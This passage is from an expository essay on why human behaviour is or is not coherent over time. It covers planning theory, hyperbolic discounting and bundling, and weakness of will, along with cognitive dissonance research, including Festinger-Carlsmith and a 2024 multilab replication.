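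However, it is too easy to explain a mistake by saying that the relevant belief must have been in another fragment. The explanation is much more useful if we can predict which information a person will be able to use for which task. For instance, it would be informative to predict that the driver will remember the closure when planning a journey on a map but forget it when driving a familiar route, and then to observe this.

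### One goal at a time

The mind may also be divided between goals. In *The Selfish Goal*, Huang and Bargh (2014) propose that goals drive a person's behaviour, sometimes without her awareness and sometimes in contradictory directions. In their view, an active goal affects how she processes information and what she is able to do, in ways that help achieve the goal but may not serve her overall interests. They conclude that selection among behaviours takes place at the level of goals, although we see the result as the behaviour of one individual. Her behaviour over time can therefore look inconsistent even if each action makes sense given the goal behind it.

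Shea's diner, who ate the bread rolls and then refused the salmon, may be an example. Perhaps when he reached the rolls his active goal was to enjoy his food, and when he reached the salmon it was to impress his friends. Each choice would then make sense given the goal active at the time, although together they served both goals badly.

Some of the evidence that people pursue goals unconsciously comes from priming experiments, in which researchers use subtle cues to influence what people do. Other psychologists have had trouble repeating some well-known priming experiments. In 1996, Bargh and colleagues reported that people walked more slowly after a word task that included words associated with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues found no such effect in 2012 when they timed people with automatic sensors. They tested walking speed, not goals, so their result doesn't refute Huang and Bargh,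 but it is a reason to be careful with evidence from priming. People can also be well aware that their goals conflict, as the diner might be.

The theory also has to explain which goal wins when several are active at once. Ainslie, better known for describing self-control as bargaining between a person's present and future selves, gives his answer in the title of *Selfish goals must compete for the common currency of reward* (2014). If Ainslie is right, the diner must have some exchange rate between pleasure and respect at any moment, and the steadier that rate is, the more coherent his behaviour will be over time. The rate might stay the same until he learns something new about the food or his friends, or it might change whenever he looks up from his plate. In the second case, his behaviour would be coherent only while one goal remained dominant.

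People can notice when their goals conflict, though, so goals probably don't just take turns. The anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, becomes more active when a person has competing goals or is preparing two incompatible responses. The diner may therefore hesitate over the rolls, remember that his friends are watching, and put the tongs down.

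## Plans, commitments and self-control

The diner could have settled the conflict on the way to the buffet by deciding how much of his friends' respect he would give up for a dish he liked. The American philosopher Michael Bratman thinks this ability to decide in advance helps explain how people with little time to think can still act coherently for months.

### What an intention adds to a desire

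Philosophers have often treated an intention as a combination of desire and belief. On this view, the driver intends to see the dentist on Thursday if she wants her tooth fixed and believes the dentist will fix it. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), argues that plans for the future do more than this. She may want to have lunch with her sister that day just as much. Once she intends to see the dentist, she stops weighing the two and starts thinking about how to get there.

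In Bratman's example, he plans to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out. That leaves a taxi or a bus after the meeting, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. He consults his desires only to choose among the options that his other plans leave open.

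His plans have to be consistent with one another and with his beliefs, and he has to work out the means by the time he needs them. He can leave the choice between taxi and bus open on Wednesday, but not when it is time to go. These requirements don't apply to desires. Bratman (2016) points out that people often want things they can't have together, or want an end without wanting the means. The driver can want to live by the sea and also want to live near her mother in Birmingham, but she can't sensibly plan to do both.

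Planning also saves thought. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) gives plans this role in a design for an artificial reasoner with limited resources. If buying a house involves ten yes-or-no questions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. If the driver settles six of the questions by spring, such as whether to buy alone and whether to stay near her office, only 2⁴ = 16 sets remain. On payday she only has to ask whether she can spare the £400, because she has already decided that a house is worth having.

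It is less clear why inconsistent plans are always a mistake. Suppose a buyer bids on two houses, knowing she can afford only one but will probably lose at least one of the auctions. This is risky, but it may be her best chance of getting a house. One could say she intends only to buy one or the other. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) accepts that the general usefulness of planning doesn't fully explain what is wrong with an inconsistency in a particular case. He adds that consistent plans are part of what it takes for a person to govern herself.

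### When to think again

A plan is of little use to someone who reconsiders it every morning. Davidson compared an intention to an "interim report" and held that a person has no general reason to act on it if her view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this underestimates how firmly people should keep to their plans when they get new information.

He imagines having decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. He has to think again if he learns that he can't get in, but not if he learns that the play is even better than he had heard. Other cases are harder, such as when the tickets cost more than he expected, or he discovers on the way that a string quartet is also playing that night. Thinking again takes time, and he may have arranged dinner and a lift home around the play. He is better off not reconsidering if he would lose more by doing so than he would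 gain by switching.

It can be reasonable to carry out a plan that one would not choose from scratch. A man who has planned to see a play might tell an economist that he would now rather hear a quartet, then go to the play anyway. He would look inconsistent by the standards of revealed preference, but he may be making good use of limited time.

A person can't work out on each occasion whether reconsidering a plan would be worthwhile, because that would itself take time. Bratman says that people usually rely on habits that prompt them to reconsider in some situations and not in others, so these habits partly determine how steadily they keep to their plans. The habits can be reasonable if they serve a person's desires well enough in the long run, even though they sometimes keep her to a bad plan.

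### How stubbornly people pursue their goals

Experiments suggest that people stick with their goals even when switching would earn them more. A common explanation is that they hate to waste what they have already put in. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) reviews evidence that this explanation is incomplete. In a 2022 study by Chu and Schulz, adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later. Some learned what each goal would require before they chose, and others only afterwards. Those who learned afterwards tended to keep the goal they had chosen, though they had not yet put anything into it.

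Holton and others published a more detailed experiment in 2024. Participants chose a goal and made progress towards it step by step, while receiving updates on the values of their own goal and the alternatives, which rose and fell independently. To do as well as possible, they sometimes had to switch goals. But their choices and reaction times showed that they took less and less notice of the alternatives as they went on. They still responded when their own goal lost value, and such a fall was more likely to make them give up than an equal rise in the value of another goal.

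The participants who stuck most firmly to their goals were also the worst at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives. Ignoring the alternatives may have kept them committed, or their commitment may have made the alternatives seem irrelevant.

In Bratman's terms, these people were quicker to reconsider when the theatre tickets went up in price than when they heard about the quartet. Their behaviour was stubborn but still purposeful, since it changed when the result became less valuable. Holton and colleagues also point out that people who won't reconsider a goal are often very flexible about how to reach it. Someone who has decided to make lasagne and finds the shop has no pasta sheets may drive to another shop without considering a different recipe.

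The review gives three reasons why such stubbornness could be useful:

- It saves thought, and it lets other people rely on the plan. A housemate can buy the pasta sheets only if the cook isn't going to make curry.
- It protects a plan from temptation, such as a takeaway on the way home. The evidence for this is thinner. In one study, reminding people of a goal such as studying made them slower to recognise a tempting word such as "basketball", but this is a priming result, so it calls for the same caution as the evidence for unconscious goals.
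- It supplies motivation when the real reason for doing something is too remote to guide each step. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed that people may take up a sport for company or exercise but, once the game starts, what drives them is the wish to win.

A footballer who took up the game for his health may keep playing on a bad knee in order to win. His conduct is coherent during the match but works against his original purpose.

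### Preferences that reverse

Temptation is a problem for planners because a reward that is close can seem worth more than a larger one they had planned to wait for. The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains this by the way people discount delayed rewards. On his account, a reward of size A that is D days away has a present value of

V = A/(1 + kD),

where k measures how impatient the person is. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. With k = 0.5 a day, a steep rate that keeps the arithmetic simple, a two-day delay halves a reward's value.

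Suppose someone can have 50 now or 100 in three days. The larger reward is worth 100/(1 + 0.5 × 3) = 40 to her now, so she takes the 50. Ten days earlier, the smaller reward was worth 50/(1 + 0.5 × 10) = 8.3 and the larger one 100/(1 + 0.5 × 13) = 13.3, so she would have chosen to wait. The two are equal at 33.3 one day before the smaller reward is due, and after that she prefers the smaller one. If value instead shrank by the same percentage for each day of delay, her preference would not change as the rewards drew nearer.

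The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Ainslie's 2001 book *Breakdown of Will* describes a drinker whose plans fail every day. In the morning he plans to stay sober so that he can get something done in the evening, but by the afternoon he prefers to drink. He has learned nothing new about alcohol since the morning, whereas a theatregoer who changes his mind because ticket prices have gone up is responding to new information.

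One solution is to make the choice early and prevent oneself from changing it. Ten days ahead, the person in the example would gladly sign an agreement that gave her the 100 and ruled out the 50. The driver does something similar if she arranges before payday for her bank to move £400 that day. But with many temptations, including most drinks, there is no third party to enforce the decision.

### Four choices as one

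Ainslie's other remedy is to treat a series of choices as a single choice, which he calls bundling. The table shows what the rewards are worth today if the same choice comes up four times, five days apart.

| Smaller reward (50) due | Worth today | Larger reward (100) due | Worth today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50.0 | Day 3 | 40.0 |
| Day 5 | 14.3 | Day 8 | 20.0 |
| Day 10 | 8.3 | Day 13 | 13.3 |
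| Day 15 | 5.9 | Day 18 | 10.0 |
| Total | 78.5 | Total | 83.3 |

Considered alone, today's smaller reward is worth 10 more to her than the larger, later one. In each of the three later choices, waiting is worth more, by 14.8 in total. So if she has to choose one policy for all four, she will wait, even though she is as impatient as before. Bundling three choices would also have been enough, by a narrow margin, but bundling two would not.

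But she doesn't have to choose one policy. She could take the 50 today and resolve to wait on the other three occasions, which would be worth 50 + 20 + 13.3 + 10 = 93.3, more than either policy in the table. This is the reasoning behind "just this once". The plan fails if she feels the same way in five days' time, and today's choice is some of the best evidence she has about whether she will. If she waits today, she gives up 10 and can gain at most 14.8 later. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it makes her at least 67 percentage points more likely to wait on each later occasion, since 10/14.8 is about 0.67.

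This is what Ainslie means by bargaining between present and future selves. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, he argues that people who predict their own behaviour in this way can make contracts with themselves without needing a separate faculty of will to enforce them. He adds that we can't predict such a person's preferences from the rewards alone. Two people with the same impatience and the same choices could behave very differently because one correctly expects to keep her resolutions and the other correctly expects to break hers.

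The remedy also works only if the series of choices has no known end. If she knew that the fourth choice was the last, she would take the 50 then, because she would have no later choices to protect. Waiting on the third occasion would therefore protect nothing either, and the same reasoning would apply to the second and the first. Saving and drinking seldom have a known last occasion, which may be one reason personal rules work for them.

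It is less clear how much people really bundle their choices. Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?*, noted that economists had modelled hyperbolic discounting and bargaining between selves extensively, but not bundling. Ainslie (2012), in *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, remarked that bundling had received surprisingly little recognition if it is central to intending anything, and that people experience themselves as basically a single self.

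### From intending to doing

Plans make behaviour coherent only if people carry them out. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments that had strengthened some people's intentions and compared their later behaviour with that of a control group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. If both were normally distributed, the typical treated person scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intention, but higher than only about 64% on behaviour.

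Prestwich (2015) concludes that intentions control behaviour less than earlier, correlational studies had suggested. But McDermott (2016) gives the average correlation in those studies as 0.53. If that correlation arose entirely because intentions cause behaviour, raising intentions by 0.66 should change behaviour by about 0.53 × 0.66, or 0.35, which is very close to the 0.36 found in the experiments. A correlation of 0.53 also leaves 72% of the variation in behaviour unexplained, so the earlier studies had not shown that intentions control behaviour tightly. The true effect of intentions may be smaller than 0.36 suggests, because a treatment that strengthens an intention can also change behaviour in other ways, for example by teaching people how to do something.

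Exercise seems to be a harder case. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, found an average correlation of 0.41 between intention and behaviour across 92 studies of exercise. Rhodes and Dickau (2012) combined experiments on physical activity and found that behaviour changed by only 0.15 standard deviations. Roughly half of the people who intend to do a certain amount of exercise do it.

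Some of the other half may have had good reasons, such as a sprained ankle. Others may never have had an intention in Bratman's sense. A person who ticks "I intend to exercise three times a week" on a questionnaire may only be reporting a wish, without having chosen the days or given up anything that conflicted. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, report that strong intentions predict behaviour better, last longer and are harder for other people to change. We would expect this from Bratman's theory, since resisting reconsideration is part of what he means by an intention.

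### Weakness of will

When the driver books her weekend away, she fails to act on a plan she still thinks is best. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will, and some doubt that it is possible. Richard Holton, for instance, thinks people in such cases are doing something else, such as acting against what they earlier thought best.

Ainslie's discounting curve fits Holton's description better than it fits the driver. When the smaller reward is close, the impatient person values it more than the larger one, so she acts on the preference she has then and against the one she had ten days before. The curve doesn't explain how someone could choose the weekend while still judging that saving is better.

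Sebo, in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, tries to explain how someone can act against a judgement she still holds. He imagines a woman who cares slightly more about her career when she is at work and slightly more about her family when she is at home. At home she would like to leave for work at ten, but she has compromised between the two outlooks and thinks of herself as a person who leaves at nine. One morning she stays in bed. She may think both that she has most reason to leave at nine and that the part of her now in control has most reason to leave at ten. If she acts on the second judgement, she goes against the first while still holding it.

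Sebo thinks this need not be irrational, but it often is, because her two outlooks usually gain so much by cooperating. His account makes good sense of remarks such as "part of me wants to stay". But it also makes excuses easy and, like the idea of fragmented beliefs, explains little unless we already know what each part values and when it takes over.

### Sotala's subagents

Kaj Sotala, writing on the discussion forum LessWrong, models the mind as a collection of subagents with different goals and no fixed chain of command, and asks how such a collection could behave coherently. He calls a person's behaviour coherent if she switches to a better strategy for reaching her goals when she learns of one. For example, if a friend points out that she could do her chores faster in a different order, she will probably change the order.

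Sotala's standard is weaker than the economists'. Someone who unknowingly pays for a circle of trades would break GARP, but she could still be coherent in Sotala's sense if she would stop once shown what she was doing. The cases that need explaining are those where people know of a better way and carry on as before.

Sotala's explanation draws on a theory of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. Several systems send them competing bids for different actions, and the strongest bid suppresses the others. Suppose a man wants to stop looking at his phone whenever he is bored. Boredom triggers a bid to look at it that hundreds of small rewards have made strong. A planning subagent may bid to let his mind wander instead, but it will usually lose until he learns to notice the urge and finds that the alternative feels better. Picturing the benefits can help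 by adding bids from other subagents whose goals those benefits would serve.

Some bids carry extra weight because they come from what Sotala calls protectors, a term he borrows from a form of psychotherapy. His example is Eric, who learned as a child that it was dangerous to disagree with people. As an adult he says yes to everything. This leaves him no time for himself, so another protector makes him avoid people who might ask him for things. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted, which gives him an excuse. The planning subagent may find a much better solution, saying no, but the first protector blocks it.

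On this account, akrasia is a disagreement among subagents. A person who fails to change doesn't really know that the change would be good, because only some of her subagents are convinced. She will change when her mind as a whole is confident enough that the new behaviour is better, no heavily weighted subagent objects, and she has enough slack in her life to try it.

The theory gives a plausible reason why some habits change overnight and others take years, but it is hard to test because, whether or not someone changes, we can say that the winning bids were stronger. Competition between bids also explains coherence over seconds better than over months. It stops someone from reaching for her phone and putting it away at the same time, but a different bid could win each time she is bored.

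### One agent or a truce

If the driver saves for a house for five years, one could say that she had a plan and kept to it, or that her competing impulses settled into a lasting compromise. Both accounts predict that she will move money into savings every payday.

The bargaining in Ainslie's account is odd, however, because the parties never meet and a later self can't punish an earlier one for cheating. All eight values in the table above belong to one person on one day, who cares about her rewards on day 18 as well as today's and adds them up. She has to predict her later choices because she can't make them yet, but anyone who plans ahead has to do the same. So the model seems to describe one agent whose preferences shift with time more naturally than it describes several. Sotala's subagents are open to a similar doubt. When a commenter suggested that they might all be a single process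 acting on contradictory beliefs and goals, Sotala found this very plausible and said he didn't know how to test which was right.

Chu and Schulz's study also counts in favour of plans. People kept to a goal they had only just chosen, with no sign that they were protecting a long series of later choices. This looks more like reluctance to reconsider an intention than like a truce. But the study provides little evidence about how people respond to strong temptation, and the results on exercise suggest that they often give in despite their intentions.

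Bratman imagines a series of eight creatures, from one that simply follows its strongest desire to one that has the same strong desires but coordinates them through plans (Keestra 2014, *Sculpting the space of actions*). On his later view, a person's plans can "speak for" her only if they form a coherent enough standpoint (Metapsychology, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*). Bratman doesn't claim that people start out unified, and making and keeping plans would then be part of how someone becomes a single agent. She could succeed at this in her finances but not in her drinking.

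The two accounts sometimes predict different behaviour. Suppose the tax office sends the driver an unexpected refund of £400, which would help her buy a house as much as her usual £400 does. If she saves on paydays only because each payday sets a precedent for the next, she has much less reason to save a refund that won't come again, and a habit tied to payday wouldn't make her save it either. If she saves it anyway, she is probably following a plan to buy a house.

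## The pressure towards consistency

If the driver spends her tax refund on a weekend away, her action no longer fits her wish to buy a house. She could put this right by saving more next month, or she could decide that she never wanted a house very much, or that £400 makes little difference to a deposit. Many psychologists think people feel pressure to make such adjustments. If so, a person's beliefs, wishes and actions could come to fit together without any plan, because she keeps changing whichever is easiest to change.

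### Balance and dissonance

The Austrian psychologist Fritz Heider proposed an early version of this idea, called balance theory, in the 1940s. Suppose the driver likes her sister, dislikes a planned bypass and finds out that her sister is campaigning for it. If liking or supporting something counts as +1 and disliking or opposing it counts as −1, the three attitudes are balanced when they multiply to +1. Here they multiply to −1, so the driver should feel some tension. She can remove it by warming to the bypass, cooling towards her sister or persuading herself that her sister doesn't really support the bypass. In this simple form, the theory doesn't predict which she will do.

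The American psychologist Leon Festinger published a more general theory in 1957. He used "cognition" for anything a person believes or knows, including what she knows about her own attitudes and actions, and called two cognitions dissonant if they don't fit together psychologically. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* summarises the theory as holding that people feel discomfort when related cognitions conflict, try to reduce that discomfort, and avoid information and situations that would make it worse. It gives the example of someone who strongly disapproves of the meat industry but eats pork chops at a family dinner.

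How much dissonance the diner feels also depends on what speaks in favour of eating the chops. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, treated the total as depending on the fraction

D/(D + C),

where D is the sum of everything that conflicts with a particular cognition and C is the sum of everything that fits it. More important cognitions count for more. If the diner's disapproval of meat has a weight of 6 and his wish for a pleasant evening has a weight of 2, the fraction is 6/8, or 0.75. He could lower it by reflecting on how much the dinner means to his parents, which might raise C to 6 and bring the fraction down to 0.5. Or he could reduce D by convincing himself that "ethical meat" doesn't really harm animals, as a meat-eater does in FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, a chapter of an open textbook. The one thing he can't change is that he has eaten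 the chops.

### One dollar or twenty

Suppose someone is paid to say something he doesn't believe. The payment gives him a reason for saying it, so the more he is paid, the less dissonance he should feel and the less he should need to change his mind. Festinger therefore predicted that opinions would change most when the payment was just enough to get him to say it.

Festinger and Carlsmith tested this with 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling a tray with twelve spools and emptying it, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then pretended that the study was over. He said that a hired student usually told some participants beforehand how enjoyable the tasks were, but couldn't come that day. He offered to pay the participant $1 or $20 to fill in. The participant then praised the tasks to a young woman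 in the waiting room, who was secretly working for the experimenters. When she replied that a friend had found the experiment boring, most participants insisted that it was interesting. A control group did the tasks but didn't have to praise them.

An interviewer who didn't know the students' groups then asked each of them what he had thought of the experiment. The students had heard in class that the psychology department was reviewing its experiments, so the interview seemed unrelated to the lie.

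| Question, on a scale from −5 to +5 | Control | $1 | $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How enjoyable were the tasks? | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| Would you like to take part in a similar experiment? | −0.62 | +1.20 | −0.25 |

The students who got $1 rated the tasks 1.4 points higher than those who got $20, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. The three groups gave similar answers about how much they had learned, a question unrelated to the lie.

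Festinger and Carlsmith secretly recorded the conversations to check whether the $1 students had persuaded themselves by putting more effort into the lie. Raters who didn't know how much each student had received found the $20 students, if anything, slightly more convincing.

The experiment was small, though, with only 20 students in each group after Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the data of 11 others. Seven of the 11 were in the $1 group, and two of those seven had told the woman that the tasks were really boring. Those two probably disliked the tasks more than most, so leaving them out may have raised the $1 group's average.

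### Settling many beliefs together

Most beliefs have links to many others, and changing one to remove a conflict can create a new conflict elsewhere. Constraint satisfaction models deal with this by settling all the linked beliefs together. Each belief has a value a, which is +1 if the person accepts it and −1 if she rejects it. Each link between two beliefs has a weight w, which is positive if they support each other and negative if they conflict. The most coherent set of values is the one that maximises

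Σ wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ,

where the sum runs over all linked pairs. A pair raises the total if its values suit the link and lowers it if they don't.

A student who lied for $1 knows that he called the tasks fun and remembers being bored, so both these beliefs keep a value of +1. Only his belief that the tasks were fun can change. Suppose that his statement supports this belief with a weight of 0.6 and his memory counts against it with a weight of −0.4. For a student who got $20, the money already explains why he made the statement, so suppose that its weight is only 0.2.

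| | Total if he accepts that the tasks were fun | Total if he rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid $1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 |
| Paid $20 | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 | −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2 |

In the model, the $1 student changes his mind and the $20 student doesn't. In the experiment, the $1 students moved only partway. A model can allow for this by letting values lie anywhere between −1 and +1. The weights were invented to produce the right answer, so the agreement with the experiment is no evidence for the model. But the model also implies that influence runs both ways along a link, so if evidence supports a conclusion, accepting the conclusion should make the evidence seem more convincing.

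Thirty beliefs have more than a billion possible sets of values, too many for anyone to compare. A network can instead take the beliefs one at a time and switch any whose neighbours support the opposite value, until no belief needs switching. Each switch raises the total, so the process always ends, though not always at the best set of values.

### Verdicts that change the evidence

Suppose a juror has to decide whether a garage is liable for a crash. She has heard three arguments for liability and two against. Each argument is convincing on its own, with a weight of 0.3, and has a link of strength 0.5 to the verdict it supports. The highest total, 2.8, comes from finding the garage liable, accepting the three arguments for and rejecting the two against. If she clears the garage, the best total is 2.2.

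Now a new witness undermines one of the three arguments for liability, so that its own weight falls from 0.3 to −0.3. The best totals for the two verdicts swap, and clearing the garage now gives 2.8. The juror changes her verdict and her opinion of the other four arguments, although she has learned nothing new about them.

Real people do something like this. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, gave college students a complex legal case with arguments on both sides. The students rated how far they agreed with each argument before seeing the case and again after reaching a verdict, and their ratings moved towards the verdict. Simon (2004) reports that when the experimenters changed the information about one point, more students decided for the side it favoured. Their views on all the other points shifted in the same direction,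 even on those with little or no connection to the changed one. The students were also very confident, although the case was difficult and ambiguous.

Psychologists call these changes coherence shifts. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* found similar shifts when experimenters varied the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof, and among people with different attitudes. When participants changed their minds about the verdict, their view of the facts changed to match, so they weren't just defending an existing prejudice.

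Some of this is reasonable. If the juror becomes convinced that the garage left a bolt loose, she should trust a mechanic less when he swears he tightened it. But the verdict gives her no reason to change her mind about an unrelated point. In the experiments, people's views probably became more coherent than the evidence justified. The extra coherence may have some practical value. Simon and Read, in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, argue that coherence-based reasoning turns a confusing mass of evidence into a clear conclusion and frees people from taxing conflict.

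### Thirty-nine laboratories repeat the experiment

Later researchers usually varied how much choice people had instead of how much they earned. They had participants write an essay against their own opinion, and either reminded them that they could refuse or simply told them to write it. Someone who had to write the essay has an excuse, like the student paid $20, so he should change his mind less.

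*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports by far the largest test of this prediction, with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The test was based on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had found a huge effect of 2.4 standard deviations with ten people in each group.

At most of the universities, the essay had to argue for higher tuition fees. The students heard that a committee would use their arguments to decide whether to raise the fees. A third group, who were also free to refuse, suggested other policies for future committees to consider. Most students had given their opinion on fees in a survey at least a week earlier.

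| | For higher fees, free to refuse | For higher fees, told to write | Neutral essay, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Being free to refuse to write an essay arguing for higher fees made no detectable difference to students' opinions. The students had noticed that they had a choice, since those who could refuse rated their freedom at 6.5 out of 9, compared with 4.4 for those told to write the essay.

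Students who argued for higher fees ended up more favourable to them than students who wrote the neutral essay, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Their average was still only about 2.6 out of 9, so most firmly opposed the increase. The neutral group changed almost half as much, perhaps because hearing that a committee was considering higher fees made the increase seem more reasonable.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Willem Sleegers, one of the project's leaders, says that the difference between students who argued for higher fees and those who wrote a neutral essay tends to support the core of Festinger's theory. The difference could have other causes, though. People who spend several minutes thinking of arguments for higher fees may persuade themselves, or, as Daryl Bem's self-perception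 theory suggests, they may infer from what they have written that they can't be strongly opposed. Neither explanation requires discomfort, but the students who argued for higher fees did report more discomfort and conflict than the neutral group.

But if discomfort had driven the change, the most uncomfortable students should have changed most, and Vaidis and colleagues found no sign of this. Among students who freely argued for higher fees, those who felt more conflicted were less favourable to the policy afterwards. This correlation doesn't refute Festinger, because the strongest opponents of higher fees may have felt the most conflict and also been the hardest to persuade.

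The result is also hard for the constraint satisfaction model to explain if an order to write the essay is supposed to weaken the essay's effect on attitudes, as the $20 payment did. The model fits better if the arguments themselves changed the writers' attitudes. Someone who writes that higher fees would pay for better libraries has a new belief that supports higher fees, whether or not she was free to refuse.

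### The reanalysis and the reply

In *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the data, comparing students by how free they said they had felt rather than by the instructions they had received. Students who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the essay's position only if they reported a high degree of choice. Pauer and colleagues take this as support for the original theory.

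In their reply, *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) point out that this is only a correlation. A student who detests higher fees may feel that nobody would freely argue for them, and may also be unlikely to change her mind. Pauer and colleagues' analysis also found that people in the neutral group who felt freer changed their attitudes less, and it isn't clear how dissonance theory would explain that. The original comparison doesn't have these problems, because the experimenters assigned the instructions at random.

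Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that even the students told to write the essay felt moderately free, so they may have felt dissonance too. Modern consent forms stress that participation is voluntary, which could make it harder now to create a group with no sense of choice. Sleegers and colleagues accept that perceived choice was higher than in most earlier studies, but they found nine studies where it was even higher, and researchers had taken those results as support for the theory.

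The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that a short unrelated task before the essay had weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues answer that people are nearly always in the middle of something, so an effect so easily weakened would seldom occur in ordinary life. They add that, under the theory, people can reduce dissonance in many ways, such as deciding the issue is trivial. If researchers can explain every failure by one they didn't measure, no experiment could count against the theory.

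The earlier evidence was weak in any case. Sleegers and colleagues found 104 experiments that used essays and varied how much choice people had. Half averaged 13.5 people or fewer per group, none averaged more than 70, and none was registered in advance. With 13 or 14 people per group, an experiment has about one chance in ten of detecting an effect as small as the difference between the two kinds of essay in 2024. Published studies that found an effect must therefore have greatly overestimated it, unless the effect used to be much larger.

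### Liking what one has chosen

Researchers have also tested whether people come to prefer something because they chose it. In a method Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, participants rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower, as if reassuring themselves that they had chosen well.

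In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that this can happen even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose the driver's liking for one lamp is 6 out of 10 and for another is 4, but her ratings vary a little from day to day, and on Monday she gives both lamps 5. When she has to choose, she will probably take the one she likes more. On Tuesday her ratings are likely to be close to 6 and 4. A gap of about 2 points has appeared between the lamps, but only because her choice was a better guide to what she liked than her first ratings were.

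Researchers can correct for this by having another group rate the items twice before choosing. Their choice can't have affected either rating, so any gap that opens between the chosen and rejected items must come from variation in the ratings. Only the extra gap in the group that chose after the first rating and before the second is evidence that choosing changes preferences.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, complained that researchers were still publishing studies that used the uncorrected method. They combined the results of studies that had dealt with the problem and found that a modest effect remained. In 2021, Enisman and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a larger set of studies. Choosing something therefore seems to make people like it a little more, and the evidence for this is now better than the evidence from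 essays.

This effect may depend on people remembering what they chose. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* (Salti, El Karoui and colleagues, 2014) linked the change in preferences to memory of the choice. That would make sense if a remembered choice acts like any other belief in the network, since a forgotten choice could no longer influence the other beliefs.

### When Prophecy Fails

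The most famous example of dissonance comes from outside the laboratory. In 1954 a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, expected a great flood on 21 December and believed that flying saucers would rescue them. Festinger, Henry Riecken, Stanley Schachter and several paid observers joined the group under false pretences. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that after the flood failed to come, members who had waited together kept their beliefs and began seeking converts. Some had given up jobs and possessions and couldn't undo this, so it was easier to decide that their faith had prevented the flood, and each convert would be further evidence that they had been right.

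Thomas Kelly, working from newly unsealed archives, argued in 2025 that this account is false. According to him, the group had been seeking converts well before December, and its members soon abandoned their beliefs. He also says the researchers interfered, and that Riecken posed as a spiritual authority. If Kelly is right, the case can't show what people do on their own when a prophecy fails.

*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the 2024 replication, combines this archival work with other evidence from outside the laboratory. It argues that cults don't tend to survive failed prophecies, that military conscripts don't come to justify their service, and that fraternities with harsher initiations don't have greater solidarity.

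The evidence about conscripts counts less against Festinger's theory than it seems to, because a conscript who faces prison if he refuses has an excellent reason to serve. Festinger would therefore expect little dissonance and little change of opinion. Fraternities are a better test, because students choose to join them and can leave.

### Is consistency wanted for itself?

Psychologists also disagree about why people would want to be consistent. Bertram Gawronski has argued that consistency is a basic motive because an inconsistency is a sign of error. If the driver believes that the bridge is shut and sees a bus crossing it, something she believes must be false, and acting on false beliefs can be harmful. On this view, an inconsistency should bother her whether or not she likes what it implies.

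Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues doubt that people have a general need for consistency. They think people's reactions to an inconsistency depend on what it means for the things they want. Suppose someone is certain that she will lose the auction for a house, and then wins it. She is delighted, even though the result contradicts what she believed.

A defender of Gawronski's view could say that when she hears the news, the contradiction makes her revise her belief, while her happiness at the prospect of owning a house hides any brief discomfort. This may be true, but then asking her how she feels won't tell us whether it is. A more useful test would compare expected and unexpected good news of the same value to see whether surprise reduces the pleasure at first.

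The 2024 replication doesn't show which of them is right. Students who argued for higher fees felt conflicted even when they had no choice, which fits the recent accounts, including Gawronski's, that give inconsistency itself a larger role than choice. But the students also believed that their arguments might help to raise their own fees, so Kruglanski could say that this prospect troubled them. In 1996 Harmon-Jones and colleagues reported that dissonance could arise without any unwanted consequences, but two of their experiments had only 10 and 11 people per group.

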